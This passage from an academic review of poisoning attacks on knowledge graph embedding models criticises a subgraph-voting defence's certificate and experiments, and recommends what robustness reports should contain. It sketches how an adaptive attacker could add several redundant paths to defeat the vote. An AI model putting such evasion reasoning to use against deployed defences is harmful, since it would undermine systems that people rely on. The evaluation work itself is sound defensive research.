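The idea is sounder for deletions. About 30 of the subgraphs already lacked the deleted triple. If 92 models voted for the answer, at least 22 of those 30 did, so the answer should keep about 73 per cent of the vote after the deletion. This would be enough if each model had one vote. But each model votes for ten entities, so a rival could have 91 votes to the winner's 92, and the formula ignores the possibility that a single deletion could reverse their order.

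The proof doesn't address either problem. Guo writes it for random noise added to a continuous input, as in image classification, and then states, without a derivation, that the result "simplifies" to the formula for triples. The algebra before that step is also wrong. For p_A = 0.92, solving the printed inequality gives a radius of 1.66 times the noise level, while the printed solution gives 3.14.

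The defence may still be useful without a guarantee. In Guo's experiments, it reduced the success rate of MaSS, which promotes false facts through added paths, from 92.3 to 8.7 per cent on TransE. The reductions on RotatE and ComplEx were similar. One reason may be that a path works only if all its triples are in the same subgraph. At p = 0.7, a path of two added triples stays intact in 49 per cent of the subgraphs, just short of a majority.

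An attacker who knew this could add several paths. If the attacker added three separate two-step paths, using six triples, at least one path would stay intact in 87 per cent of the subgraphs. Guo tests what the thesis calls an adaptive attack, which makes 50 edits and succeeds in 12 to 15 per cent of cases. But the thesis describes it only as concentrating edits on entities with many triples, which isn't a strategy against the vote. Guo also takes the result to confirm the guarantee, but the certificate covers far fewer than 50 edits.

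The tests of soft labels, noise filters and subgraph voting described here measure how well these defences cope with noise or existing attacks. None of them includes an attacker who knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it, and such an attacker could do more damage.

### What a robustness report should contain

A credible robustness report needs several white-box and several black-box attacks, because no single method was best on every model and graph. The white-box attacks could include gradient similarity, the Direct attack and Kelpie, and the black-box attacks could include a rule-based and a text-based attack. If the system returns scores, the report should also include an attack that uses them. If the system has a defence, at least one attack should specifically target that defence.

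A robustness report should give the worst result for each target as well as the average for each attack. Suppose two targets each have a reciprocal rank of 1. One attack lowers the first to 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged, and another attack does the reverse. Each attack leaves a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.55, but choosing the stronger attack for each target would leave 0.10. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same procedure for images.

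The worst of many noisy results exaggerates the damage, so testers should apply the selected edits together and measure the damage again in five runs with new seeds. These runs also show whether edits that worked in separate attacks still work together.

Every result needs two comparisons, one with the model retrained on unchanged data and one with random edits near the targets. A robustness report should also give the spread between seeds, the number of targets and the filter set used before and after the attack.

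Testers should use several budgets, such as one, two, four and eight edits per target. They should report additions separately from deletions, since a real attacker may be able to make only one kind of edit. They should also use at least one sparse and one dense graph, because the results on WN18RR and FB15k-237 differ so much that testing on either graph alone would be misleading.

Such a report is feasible. Testing eight attacks and random editing with two kinds of edit, four budgets and five seeds takes 360 training runs for each combination of model and graph, plus five for the retraining baseline. Three models on two graphs take 2,190 runs, and checking the selected edits with new seeds adds 240, for a total of 2,430. Memariani and colleagues made more than twice as many for *Mind The Margins*.
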